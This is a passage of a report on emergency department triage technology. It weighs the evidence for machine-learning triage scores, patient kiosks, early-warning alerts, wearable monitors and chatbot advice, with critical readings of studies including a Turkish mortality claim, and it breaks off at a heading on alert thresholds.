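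2. A model specific to that hospital calculates three probabilities. One is that the patient will need critical care, meaning that she goes to intensive care or dies in hospital. Another is that she will have emergency surgery within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge her. The last is that the hospital will admit her.
3. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the software suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.
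4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the suggested level and a short explanation.
5. The nurse accepts the suggestion or picks another level.

For example, the model might give the 62-year-old woman with the aching chest a 2% chance of critical care, a 1% chance of emergency surgery and a 30% chance of admission (these numbers are invented). If the hospital's threshold for level 2 were a 5% chance of critical care, she would fall below it, and her chance of admission would probably put her at level 3. But her ache is across her chest and upper abdomen, so the nurse could record it as either "chest pain" or "abdominal pain". The model may give quite different risks for the two, so the nurse's choice could change her level. Patients with a torn aorta present the same difficulty, since fewer than half of those studied by Sax and colleagues had chest pain as one of their first two complaints.

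The explanation comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that produced it. The software estimates how much each input raised or lowered the patient's risk by comparing predictions with and without that input across many combinations of the others. It then puts the largest contributions into a sentence, for example that the patient's age and heart rate raised her risk. A nurse can use this to spot a mistyped pulse, but not to check whether the model lacked relevant information, because the explanation covers only the inputs the model received. The inputs listed above don't include the ECG, the patient's pain or how ill the patient looks.

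The three outcomes are also an imperfect measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may go home the same day. A diabetic patient who needs a dose of glucose may also go home that day. In the California study, giving glucose was the most common reason for a level 3 rating to look too low. Neither patient necessarily needs intensive care, surgery or admission, so a model that predicts only those outcomes could rate both as low risk. An older man with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted, but he can often wait safely once he has had pain relief. The nurse has to account for such cases when setting priority.

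Training a model on outcomes such as admission, rather than on the triage levels that nurses chose in the past, removes one source of bias. But admission is also a human decision. If doctors have tended to send home patients from one group who were as ill as the patients they admitted from other groups, the model will learn that the first group is at lower risk. A hospital can check for this by comparing the tool's errors between groups.

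### Whether the predictions beat ordinary triage

When tested on past records, prediction models usually rank patients better than triage scales do. In their October 2026 review, Ashour and colleagues found four studies that predicted critical care or deterioration in adult ED patients and also reported how well conventional triage did. Conventional triage had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect ranking. The models had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89, with a pooled value of 0.874.

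The four results varied more than chance would explain, and the reviewers estimate that a model in a new setting could score from 0.80 to 0.92. Many of the studies they reviewed included no tests at other hospitals, and many included little information on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% become critically ill. A tool like TriageGO needs good calibration as well as good ranking because it uses fixed probability cut-offs to assign triage levels. If a model predicted twice the true risk for every patient, it would still rank them correctly but would put far too many in level 2.

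Ashour and colleagues also modelled the effects of better predictions. Per 10,000 visits, they projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms, in which staff would treat a patient as urgent without need. A department with 200 visits a day would see roughly one or two extra false alarms a day. That may be acceptable if a cubicle is free. In a full department, each false alarm makes another patient wait longer, and how much delay this causes depends on where the hospital sets its threshold.

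The reviewers calculated these numbers from published accuracy figures, and nobody observed them in a working ED. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, the reviewers generally assumed 5% to 10% of visits. In the Kaiser Permanente hospitals, only 1.3% of ED patients went to intensive care. A department with so few critically ill patients would have fewer missed cases for software to catch.

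### What changed at three American departments

Taylor and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) studied the tool in daily use at three EDs in one US health system, comparing 174,648 visits from before and after the departments introduced it. Before the change, triage identified 78.8% of the patients who went on to need critical care, and afterward it identified 83.1%. For every 1,000 such patients, triage identified 43 more and still missed 169. The median time from arrival to a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

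Levin and colleagues reanalysed the data to work out the tool's financial effects and reported how the levels shifted. The shares below for levels 1 and 2 are what remains after subtracting the shares for the other levels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the ED | 311 min | 292 min |

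The department caught more critically ill patients even though the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell slightly, so the improvement didn't come from calling more people urgent. The largest change was that nurses assigned levels 4 and 5 much more often. These patients commonly go to a fast-track area where staff can treat them without a bed, which probably accounts for much of the time saved. But a patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 loses priority, so a hospital that copies the approach should count how many of its level 4 and 5 patients turn out to be seriously ill.

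Some of the researchers had a commercial interest in the result. Three of Taylor's co-authors, Scott Levin, Ben Steinhart and Jeremiah Hinson, list Danaher, the company behind the tool, as an affiliation on the economic study. Levin is also that study's corresponding author. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but nobody without a stake in the product has yet repeated the result at another health system.

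The before-and-after design is a bigger limitation, because researchers can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The three departments started using the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, so a single local event is unlikely to explain everything. But those two years included several waves of COVID-19, changes in staffing and the return of patients who had stayed away. The economic study compared the 180 days before each start date with the 180 days after it, so it compared different seasons. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences and still attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved per stay to the tool, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Training may also have had an effect, since nurses learning a new triage tool also get a refresher in triage.

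The triage level may also affect the outcome. A patient at level 2 gets closer monitoring and an earlier examination, and her doctors may be readier to send her to intensive care. This could explain some of the rise from 78.8% to 83.1%. Earlier recognition could plausibly reduce deaths, but the increase in recognition doesn't show that any deaths were prevented.

Hospitals with long waits have another reason for caution. At these three departments, half the patients reached a care area within 12 minutes even before the departments introduced the tool. An English hospital can infer little from a four-minute reduction there about a patient who would have waited six hours. A median also doesn't measure the longest waits, which account for most of the danger.

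Much of the benefit to the hospitals was financial. Visits rose by 9.6% without extra staff or space, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. Levin and colleagues calculate that a full department whose efficiency improves by 5% could pay up to $66.02 per visit for such a tool and still break even. This figure applies if most of the department's costs stay the same when more patients come. If each extra visit costs as much as the average one, the figure falls to $4.69. Both figures depend on the department using the time saved to treat more patients. A hospital that buys the tool for safety could instead spend some of that time reassessing patients who are still waiting.

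### The Turkish study with 61% lower odds of death

One study does report fewer deaths. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage systems at a public hospital in Istanbul that sees about 3,000 emergency patients a day. Over 23 days in autumn 2024, nurses sorted 6,000 adults with the ESI, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica, a commercial program. To use Infermedica, the nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, plus medical history and vital signs where available. The program then asks follow-up questions and suggests an urgency category.

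| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 min | 25 min | 35 min |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients at "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the ED were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the ESI. If triage with Infermedica caused these differences, it would be among the most effective treatments in emergency medicine, so the result needs a close look.

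The confidence interval allows an estimate of the number of deaths. Boğa gives an odds ratio of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47), so the standard error of its logarithm is ln(0.47 / 0.32) / 3.92, or about 0.098. When deaths are fairly uncommon, the square of the standard error is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of deaths in the two groups. Since a is about 0.39 times b, this gives around 145 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with the Manchester system. The total is probably around 500, but the estimate is rough because Boğa adjusted for other factors.

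That would mean about one patient in 16 in the Manchester group died before leaving the ED. But Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs and those who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, the people most likely to die there. In the English study by Jones and colleagues, about 87 in every 1,000 patients died within 30 days, and all the patients in that study were ill enough to be admitted to a ward. A group that excluded the sickest ED patients seems unlikely to come close to that rate within hours.

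The size of the effect is just as hard to explain. The difference between 370 and 145 deaths amounts to one death avoided for every 27 patients, yet the average wait differed by only 20 minutes. Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who stayed six to eight hours. For triage alone to explain Boğa's result, a 20-minute difference would have to affect mortality about three times as much as a stay of six to eight hours, and do so in patients without an obvious emergency.

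A simpler explanation is that the groups differed from the start. Boğa classed patients as "poor risk" from their vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis, and says the same definition applied to all three groups. Random allocation should have put similar numbers in each, but the Manchester group had 1,198 poor-risk patients and the Infermedica group had 593. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between groups of 6,000. Either sicker patients went into the Manchester group, or the triage system influenced how staff classified patients. The poor-risk category also includes patients who need immediate intervention, although the study was supposed to exclude them.

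Boğa describes the study as randomised in some passages and observational in others. The adjusted analysis controls for triage category, but the systems being tested assign that category, so the adjustment can't make the comparison fair. Two physicians checked 300 charts from each group for triage errors, but the reported ESI error rate of 2.17% doesn't correspond to a whole number of patients out of 300. The ethics committee approved the research in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived consent, reasoning that patients received nothing beyond standard care. However, the hospital's standard triage had been a three-colour scheme, which was not one of the three systems in the study.

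Boğa warns that the study can't establish cause and effect. Triage alone almost certainly doesn't explain a 61% reduction in the odds of death, given the difference between the groups and the number of deaths that reduction implies. A hospital should leave the figure out of its case for buying software until another team has repeated the trial with balanced groups and published the deaths in each.

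### A model that staff apply without software

A hospital may be able to use machine learning at triage without running software there. In a trial at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, researchers reduced a model to a decision tree, which is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Staff apply the tree without software. The ESI is already a decision tree, but experts wrote its questions. Researchers who start from a model can instead choose the questions and cut-offs that best separated past patients.

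This approach avoids several of the problems above. A nurse can see exactly which answer led to the decision, so nobody has to generate an explanation. The tree needs no link to the electronic record and still works when the computers are down. But a tree short enough to use at a busy desk must ignore most of the information a full model would use, and staff have to remember to apply it to every patient. If the mix of patients changes, someone has to draw a new tree.

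The Mayo approach also suggests a better test for commercial tools. Taylor and colleagues compared software with the triage used before it. A hospital could instead compare software with a one-page decision tree based on the same data, and pay for the software only if it does clearly better.

### Language models and diagnosis at the door

TriageGO calculates risks from a fixed list of inputs, whereas a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the notes. In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study that compared o1-preview, a model from OpenAI, with doctors on real emergency cases, using written records alone, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. The researchers randomly selected 76 charts from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Hoodline (2026), the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases from the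 information available at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors.

The model answered correctly in about 51 of the 76 cases, compared with 42 and 38 for the doctors. With so few cases, the model's 67% has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points either way. Two other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them, which makes favouritism unlikely. But according to *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026), the doctors who competed with the model were specialists in internal medicine. They were not emergency physicians or triage nurses, and they worked from the chart without seeing the patient. The gap between the model and the doctors narrowed at later stages, when the chart held more information.

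The study was published more than a year after its first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), so the model it tested was already old. Newer models may well do better on the same charts, but better diagnosis wouldn't show whether a language model can decide the order in which patients are seen.

A diagnosis identifies the illness, while a triage level indicates how soon the patient needs care. Two people can both have a kidney stone, but the one who also has a fever and low blood pressure may die without rapid treatment. A program that correctly diagnoses a kidney stone in both doesn't help the nurse decide which patient should be seen first. A nurse can also correctly assign level 1 to a patient who is struggling to breathe without knowing whether the cause is asthma, a blood clot or heart failure.

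The scoring in Boston also generally favored the most probable diagnosis, while a triage nurse must look for the worst plausible illness, even when it is unlikely. For the woman with the aching chest, indigestion might be the most probable diagnosis, but the nurse still has to act on the smaller chance of a heart attack. To test a model for triage, researchers would have it assign a priority level to every arrival, then count the dangerous cases it placed too low and the well patients it moved ahead of others.

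The notes are also partly the result of human triage, because someone had already talked to the patient, decided which details mattered and written them down. A model that reads the record starts from that work, so the Boston result doesn't show what it would do with a frightened patient who describes her symptoms badly.

Diagnostic software might still help with cases that ordinary triage misses. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, suggests that a program could check patients' records in the background for missed diagnoses. If a model flagged a possible torn aorta in a patient with a normal ECG and continuing pain, a doctor might order the scan. Before relying on the model, a hospital would need to know how often it does this for patients who are well, since each alert could lead to another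 scan and lengthen the queue.

### Self-check-in kiosks

NHS England wants hospitals to introduce tablets or touchscreens on which arriving patients enter their details themselves and answer questions about their symptoms and medical history. LBC's *Health bosses introducing 'iPad-style check-ins' for A&E patients* reports that 18 hospital sites already use the system and that others are under pressure to adopt it by winter. According to Yesil (2026), in *NHS Emergency Rooms Deploy Digital Triage Kiosks*, patients in Glasgow now check in at touchscreens instead of first waiting to speak to a receptionist, and the system there also collects symptoms in a structured form.

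In the English scheme, staff use patients' answers at the kiosk to decide who needs help at once and who can safely wait, according to Polish Express' *NHS wprowadza cyfrową selekcję pacjentów. Osoby z drobnymi dolegliwościami mogą być odsyłane*. Patients with minor problems may get an appointment for the same day or the next, or a referral to a GP, pharmacist, physiotherapist or mental health clinic. Wrongly sending a patient elsewhere is potentially more dangerous than misjudging how urgent she is, because staff can't notice that she has got worse if she has gone home.

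A hospital considering a kiosk should ask how soon a nurse reads each set of answers. If a nurse reads them within a few minutes, the kiosk mostly saves typing. If the software ranks patients first and the nurse works down the list, someone whose answers look mild may wait a long time before seeing any clinician.

The most striking figure in favour of kiosks comes from East Lancashire Hospitals, where the average wait reportedly fell from 178 minutes to 94. But the average could fall that far even if no patient who stayed was seen sooner. If half the patients left after ten minutes with an appointment elsewhere and the other half waited 178 minutes, as before, the average would be 94. There is no evidence that this happened, and sending minor cases elsewhere may well have freed staff for everyone else. To find out, the hospital would have to publish waits for the patients who stayed, by acuity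 level, and the number of redirected patients who came back or needed admission within a few days.

There is a little evidence on how well patients triage themselves on a screen in an ED. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, reviewed a Canadian study in which 281 ED patients and 300 primary care patients used a waiting-room tablet that followed a fixed decision tree. The tablet recognised all ten emergencies, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 70%. It over-triaged 27% of the ED patients. It agreed with a doctor's triage category for 85% of primary care patients and 73% of all patients, which implies agreement of only about 60% in the EDs. Software that works reasonably well in primary care may therefore do worse with ED patients.

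The strongest objection is that the software could disadvantage people who can't use the screen, or who use it but describe their illness badly. Dennis Reed of Silver Voices, which campaigns for people over 60, told LBC that older people who don't like to complain could be placed behind those who describe their symptoms more forcefully. The Patients Association wants a guarantee that older and disabled patients, and those with little access to technology, won't lose out because they couldn't use a kiosk.

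Researchers have hardly tested whether these fears are justified. Alamoudi and colleagues found four studies of triage tools that patients use themselves in primary care, including the Canadian one. None compared accuracy between patient groups, such as ages or sexes, even where the researchers had the data to do so. Three mentioned digital skills as a possible barrier, but none measured them. People who couldn't use the screen may never have joined the studies, in which case the published accuracy applies only to those who could.

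A staffed desk beside the kiosks answers part of the objection, provided that patients who use the desk don't lose their place. If a kiosk records arrivals at once while a man with poor eyesight queues ten minutes for a receptionist, the system starts counting his wait ten minutes late. A hospital can count waits from when patients enter and compare under-triage between those who used a kiosk and those who did not. A nurse can also look over the whole queue, including people who have not yet checked in, because someone too ill to operate a touchscreen may need care first.

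## Detecting deterioration in patients who are already waiting

Even a correct acuity level goes out of date if the patient gets worse, and departments often collect little new information on waiting patients. *Surveillance of Patients in the Waiting Area* (Hubner, Schober and colleagues, 2015) describes a large ED in Vienna where staff routinely measured vital signs only once, on arrival.

Recent figures from England suggest that many patients there don't get a second set of observations either. The ED at Royal Sussex County Hospital sees more than 94,000 patients a year, or about 258 a day. In the first ten days after it moved from paper to digital charts, staff completed nearly 4,000 sets, according to UHSussex, the trust that runs it. That is about one and a half sets per patient. If every patient had at least one set, at most about 55% had a second. Some of the others probably had minor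 injuries and went home quickly. But staff measure the sickest patients many times, which leaves even fewer repeat sets for everyone else.

### An overdue reassessment

The simplest trigger is an overdue set of observations. The software needs only the time of the last set and a rule for how soon the next is due. Because this trigger doesn't depend on the measurements themselves, it can draw attention to a neglected patient whatever her illness. But it can't detect a decline that begins and ends between two checks, and if six patients are overdue, it doesn't show which of them is ill. It also relies on staff recording observations promptly. In the Fredericton case, the nurse entered one set of measurements four hours late, so a timer would have prompted her to repeat a check she had already done.

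Without a timer, staff decide whom to check again, and they tend to choose patients who already look ill. In the 493,211 Spanish visits covered by *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department*, patients were more likely to be re-evaluated after triage if they were older or male, or had lower oxygen saturation. After adjustment for such differences, patients at levels 2 and 3 had lower odds of re-evaluation than patients at level 1. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it can leave out patients who looked fairly well on arrival, whom a timer would also cover.

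The best ED evidence on these prompts comes from the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford. In 2012 and 2013, staff replaced paper charts with handheld devices that calculated an early-warning score and prompted them to take further observations under the local protocol. *Implementing an electronic observation and early warning score chart* (Pullinger, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) compared 3,219 patients before the change with 3,352 after it. The share with an accurate score on record rose from 52.7% to 92.9%.

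Much of that increase came from lost paper records, as the researchers could find full documentation for only two-thirds of the earlier patients. Among patients with full documentation, the share with an accurate score still rose from 76.7% to 100%. Staff also took a larger share of their observations from patients with high scores after the change. This may be due to the prompts or to the month of training that came with them.

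The new charts made no measurable difference to patients' outcomes. In both periods 2.36% of patients died within 30 days. That was fewer than 80 deaths in each group, too few to detect a modest effect. The study took place in "majors", the area for more seriously ill patients, where each patient had a cubicle and a bedside monitor. A nurse who gets a prompt about someone in the waiting room first has to find the patient, who may be in the toilet or outside.

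### An early-warning score over a limit

An alert based on an early-warning score needs a full, recent set of vital signs. It can detect small changes that add up, as in the woman whose NEWS2 score rose from 1 to 6, but it cannot detect an illness that leaves vital signs normal.

The bedside monitors in Oxford recorded data at least every 30 seconds, so Pullinger and colleagues could calculate how long each patient spent above the local alert threshold. In the first period, 68 patients died, had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or had to move to the resuscitation room. They spent a median of 22.9% of their monitored time above the threshold, compared with 2.7% for patients who had none of these events.

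High scores are therefore a sign of danger, but the scores of patients with and without such an event overlapped a lot. A quarter of the 68 patients who had one spent less than 3.6% of their monitored time above the threshold. In a four-hour stay, that would be less than nine minutes, which a nurse who took observations once or twice could easily miss. A quarter of the 2,682 patients without such an event, about 670 people, spent more than 14.9% of their time above the threshold. Oxford's alert threshold was a score of 3 on a different scale from NEWS2, so the exact percentages won't apply to other hospitals.

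Some English departments already use such alerts. Digital Health's *Sussex emergency department launches electronic prescribing* (2026) reports that the ED at Princess Royal Hospital in Sussex began using digital observations in February 2026. UHSussex's *Princess Royal Hospital A&E first to go live* describes early-warning scores and alerts for signs that a patient is getting worse, including signs of sepsis. The trust expects deterioration to be recognised earlier, but its announcements give no figures on whether patients have done better.

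### An abnormal result that nobody has opened

This trigger can catch a dangerous blood result in a patient with normal vital signs, and it might have helped Stacey Ross in Winnipeg. To use it, the software needs a link to the laboratory, a limit for each test and a record of who has opened the result.

An alert based on blood results can miss an illness in its early hours. For example, troponin takes time to rise after a heart attack, so the first sample may be normal. If the alert stops as soon as anyone opens the result, a clerk or a doctor from another department can also switch it off by accident. It is safer to keep the alert active until someone responsible for the patient records a decision.

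### How developers build a learned risk score

Developers build a learned score from the records of past visits. They pick a moment in each visit, such as two hours after arrival, and collect what the record contained at that moment. Then they check whether the patient later deteriorated and mark the example yes or no, which is called its label. The model learns which combinations of inputs tend to go with a yes, and calculates a probability of deterioration for each new patient.

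Deterioration has no single definition, so developers have to choose an outcome they can find in the records. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reviewed eight studies whose models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, critical care and admission. A model that predicts cardiac arrest is closer to what a triage nurse wants to know than one that predicts admission, but it has far fewer examples to learn from.

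A model's time window matters as much as the outcome it predicts. One of the models Kim and colleagues describe predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.94 at six hours and 0.90 at one week. The higher AUC doesn't make the six-hour version more useful, because many patients that close to death already look very ill. With a one-week window, a frail man with advanced cancer may have a high score even if he hasn't got worse since this morning. A waiting-room alert needs a window long enough for staff to act, but short enough that the alert justifies seeing the patient next.

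Models usually use the latest vital signs, changes since the previous set, age, main complaint and test results. Some of these inputs also reflect what staff were thinking. For example, a doctor who orders a lactate test often suspects sepsis. A model that uses the order as an input will do well on past records, but its alert will come after the doctor is worried. Patients in the waiting room may not have seen a doctor, in which case there will be no order for the model to use.

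Treatment causes a more serious problem because it changes the recorded outcomes the model learns from. Suppose 100 past patients had the same low blood pressure and fast pulse, and that 40% of such patients deteriorate without treatment. Staff noticed 80 of them and gave fluids and antibiotics, which cut their risk to 10%, so 8 deteriorated. Nobody noticed the other 20, and 8 of them deteriorated too. The records show 16 deteriorations in 100 patients, so the model learns that this pattern carries a 16% risk. An untreated patient in the waiting room with the same signs has a 40% risk, but if the alert threshold is 20%, the software would send no alert about her.

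Developers have several ways to deal with this, but none fully solves it. They can leave out treated patients, but the patients who remain may have gone untreated because they looked well. They can count the start of treatment as a deterioration, but the model then learns to predict what staff do. Or they can add treatment to the model and estimate each patient's risk without treatment, but this works only if the records show why staff treated some patients and not others. Testing the model on more past records won't reveal the error, because those records contain the same distorted labels. A hospital therefore has to ask the developer how it handled patients in the training data who improved after treatment.

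Most of the studies Kim and colleagues reviewed used past records. The models were also built for triage, so a high AUC in those studies doesn't establish how well a model would rescore someone three hours into a wait.

### When the data are four hours old

Suppose a nurse takes observations from the woman with the aching chest on arrival and again four hours later, and she starts to get worse after one hour. The software recalculates her NEWS2 score every 15 minutes. The middle column below shows the score a nurse would find by measuring her at each hour (the values for hours two and four are invented).

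| Hours since arrival | Score if a nurse measured her | Score in the software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |

Between the two sets of observations, the software calculates her score 15 times and gets 1 every time. Recalculating every minute or using a more accurate model would make no difference, because the inputs haven't changed. Developers could add the length of the wait as an input, so that her score would rise as the hours passed. But the increase would reflect only the time waited, so it would be the same for every patient who started with the same values, including those who were getting better.

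The same problem exists on wards. *Continuous Monitoring of Vital Signs in the General Ward Using Wearable Devices* points out that nurses can miss a decline between two measurements, and that a decline at night may go unnoticed until morning.

A reminder to repeat observations every hour would reveal her score of 6 at hour three, an hour earlier than the original schedule. A reminder every two hours would help less, because the nurse would find a score of 3 at hour two, below the threshold of 5, and the next set would not be due until hour four. The extra set would help only if someone responded to the rise from 1 to 3. A model that accounts for changes between sets could be useful at that point, but only because a nurse had taken the second set.

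More frequent checks also take time. At Singapore's National University Hospital, each check on a ward takes about two minutes, according to The Straits Times' *NUH to introduce smartwatches for inpatient vital signs monitoring*. At that rate, checking 40 waiting patients hourly would take 80 minutes of nursing time per hour, more than one nurse can do. Checking them every two hours would take 40 minutes per hour. A department with one nurse for the waiting room could use a risk score on arrival to decide which patients need hourly checks and which can go longer between checks. This may be a better use for a model than recalculating risk from old data.

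### Wearables and cameras in emergency departments

A wearable sensor keeps data current by taking new measurements without a nurse. It must be charged and wirelessly connected, the patient must be willing to wear it, and someone must look at the results. It can detect changes in pulse, breathing or oxygen levels between manual checks, but not worsening pain or an abnormal blood test.

Hubner and colleagues tried this in the Vienna waiting area in 2014. Patients wore a blood pressure cuff, a finger sensor and a sensor on the lower ribs. The devices measured pulse, breathing and oxygen saturation every 15 minutes and blood pressure every 30 minutes, and sent the readings to screens at the triage desk and in the staff break room. Four of the 230 patients dropped out. The other 226 wore the devices for a median of about three hours. More than half of them had come in with chest pain.

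The equipment worked, and 86% of patients who answered a questionnaire said they felt safe and well looked after. But no patient needed an urgent decision during the study, because of the readings or otherwise, so the study can't show whether monitoring prevents harm. The researchers nevertheless assume that 15 devices would identify one patient each day before a life-threatening decline, and save one life a year.

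A rough calculation can test the assumption that the devices would catch one deteriorating patient a day. If each patient wears a device for three hours, 15 devices could cover at most 120 patients a day, so one catch a day would mean catching at least one in every 120 patients. At that rate, the study should have found about two such patients. It found none, which would happen about 15% of the time even at that rate, so the result neither supports the assumption nor rules it out.

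The devices also changed where staff treated people. Some patients with an irregular heartbeat would previously have gone straight to a monitored bed in the acute care unit. With the sensors on, staff kept them in the outpatient area and gave their heart rhythm time to return to normal. This frees beds, but it also means sicker patients rely on the device.

Reed, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Physiological deterioration in the Emergency Department*, fitted a wearable monitor to Edinburgh patients in the second and third Manchester triage categories, alongside their usual care. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review by Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026), reports that the device detected deterioration an average of 39 minutes earlier than standard monitoring. Reed (2021) discloses that the device's maker, Current Health, funded the study and employed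 three of its authors.

More frequent measurement alone would produce a lead of roughly this size. If patients can start to decline at any time between two manual checks, the next check comes, on average, half an interval after the decline begins, so a 39-minute lead would fit checks about 80 minutes apart. In a waiting room with checks every four hours, the average lead could be two hours, but the patient benefits only if someone acts during that time.

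The readings also have to be accurate enough for the score that uses them. Sossong and colleagues cite a study of ED patients with suspected sepsis in Rwanda, in which a wearable's readings correlated with manual ones at 0.87 for heart rate and 0.75 for breathing rate. Correlation doesn't measure agreement, since a device that always counted five breaths too many would still correlate perfectly with manual counts. Under NEWS2, 20 breaths a minute scores no points and 21 scores two, so a small error can trigger an alert or prevent one.

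In *Advantage of Vital Sign Monitoring Using a Wireless Wearable Device*, researchers also trained a model to predict septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, from continuous heart and breathing rates in stable ED patients with fever. It predicted shock earlier than models based on manual measurements. They ran the analysis afterwards, so no doctor acted on the predictions, and the study can't show whether the extra time would have helped patients.

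In *Coupling Wearable Devices and Decision Theory in the United States Emergency Department*, Nino, Claudio and colleagues (2020) propose that patients wear sensors after triage. Software would combine the readings into a single priority for each patient using multi-attribute utility theory, which weights each factor by its importance. This would rank waiting patients continuously, but the system is still a design and needs testing.

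A camera could cover a whole waiting room without anyone wearing a device. It might detect a patient who has slumped in a chair or stopped moving, but could miss one who sits still while her blood pressure falls. It would also film everyone else in the room. The ED studies described here tested wearables, so their results can't be used to judge the accuracy of cameras.

Sossong and colleagues conclude that ED evidence on continuous monitoring is limited to feasibility, accuracy and prediction. They rate continuous monitoring the hardest to set up of the six technologies they reviewed, and think a hospital with limited resources can reasonably postpone it. That advice is sensible for a department that can't yet manage a second set of manual observations.

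### Evidence from hospital wards

Most of the encouraging results for wearables come from wards. The Singapore hospital tested smartwatches on 30 inpatients for a month while nurses continued their usual checks. The watches detected 18 abnormal changes, up to two hours earlier than manual observations. The Straits Times reports only this maximum, so the average lead may have been much shorter, and it doesn't report how many of the changes led to treatment. The hospital expects the watches to cut each check from two minutes to about 40 seconds by entering readings automatically, which could matter more to a busy ED than the earlier detection.

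Even with frequent measurements, an early-warning score can miss patients who deteriorate. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device* describes a study at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that recruited 410 inpatients at high risk of getting worse. The researchers analysed only the 217 patients with more than 200 measurement sessions each, which left out almost half of the recruits. Of those 217, 24 deteriorated, and a score based on the wearable data gave a warning for 16 of them.

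In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of inpatient research, 33 of the 39 studies that assessed early recognition reported a benefit. Some alerts came up to ten hours before the next scheduled check. But earlier recognition has not reliably led to better outcomes on wards. The combined trials and studies that Sossong and colleagues summarise show no clear reduction in major complications or intensive care admissions, and their findings on deaths conflict.

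Sensors are also easier to use on a ward, where the patient has a bed, a diagnosis and a nurse responsible for her. A patient in the waiting room may have none of these, and she may leave with the device still on her wrist.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Only the patient is present for the whole wait, and she can feel pain and nausea that no sensor measures. Some patients now describe their symptoms to a chatbot while they wait. Shaw Local's *Patients turning to AI chatbots for medical advice, risking dangerous missteps* (2026) reports a Kaiser Family Foundation poll which found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. That figure includes questions asked anywhere, so the share who ask in a waiting room is probably much smaller.

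Ashleigh Ronald waited seven hours in a Calgary ED with nausea and worsening pain. CBC News published her account in January 2026, and the blogger rawveg retells it in *When AI Reassures the Dying*. Ronald typed her symptoms into ChatGPT, which suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of type 1 diabetes in which acids build up in the blood and can kill within hours. It also said she needed insulin and intravenous fluids. She used the answer to argue for treatment with the nurses and got a drip. Tests later confirmed moderate to severe ketoacidosis.

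According to the blog, a second-hand source, the chatbot's answer led to earlier treatment, but it isn't clear how much earlier. Nurses might have reached the same conclusion soon afterwards, and the blog doesn't give her triage level or the results of any tests on arrival. A blood test for glucose and ketones, the acids involved, can quickly confirm or rule out the suspicion, so staff could use what Ronald told them without having to trust the chatbot.

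Bethany Crystal, a New York woman, asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs, and it told her to seek immediate evaluation for possible bleeding (Michigan Public, 2026). Doctors later diagnosed a rare disorder that lowers the number of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. Stories like hers tend to come from people the advice helped, because a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect the advice with what happened next, or may not live to describe it.

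The same blog reports a less favourable result for ChatGPT Health, a medical version that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In a study by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, it under-triaged 52% of the cases that physicians classed as emergencies, including ketoacidosis, for which it advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. The study tested advice on whether to seek emergency care, so the 52% doesn't directly apply to people already in an ED. For them, the main danger is that a reassuring answer persuades them to stay quiet or go home.

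Some patients leave without such advice. In Global News' *Patients detail ‘disaster’ inside emergency departments of Alberta hospitals*, an Edmonton man describes leaving without being seen after six hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath. Timers and sensors can do little for patients who have left unless someone phones them.

A hospital can text waiting patients every hour to ask whether their symptoms are worse, and send a nurse to anyone who replies yes. This uses what patients know without recommending a chatbot. It would pick up continuing chest pain, which NEWS2 leaves out, but it would miss patients who can't use a phone, can't read the message or are too ill to reply. If a patient says a chatbot has told her she is in danger, the nurse can ask what has changed and take new observations.

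## Setting the alert threshold

New information about a waiting patient, whether from a nurse, a sensor or a text message, triggers an alert only if it raises her estimated risk above a threshold the hospital has chosen. In choosing the threshold, the hospital decides how much staff time to spend on each extra patient caught.

### Two thresholds for one waiting room

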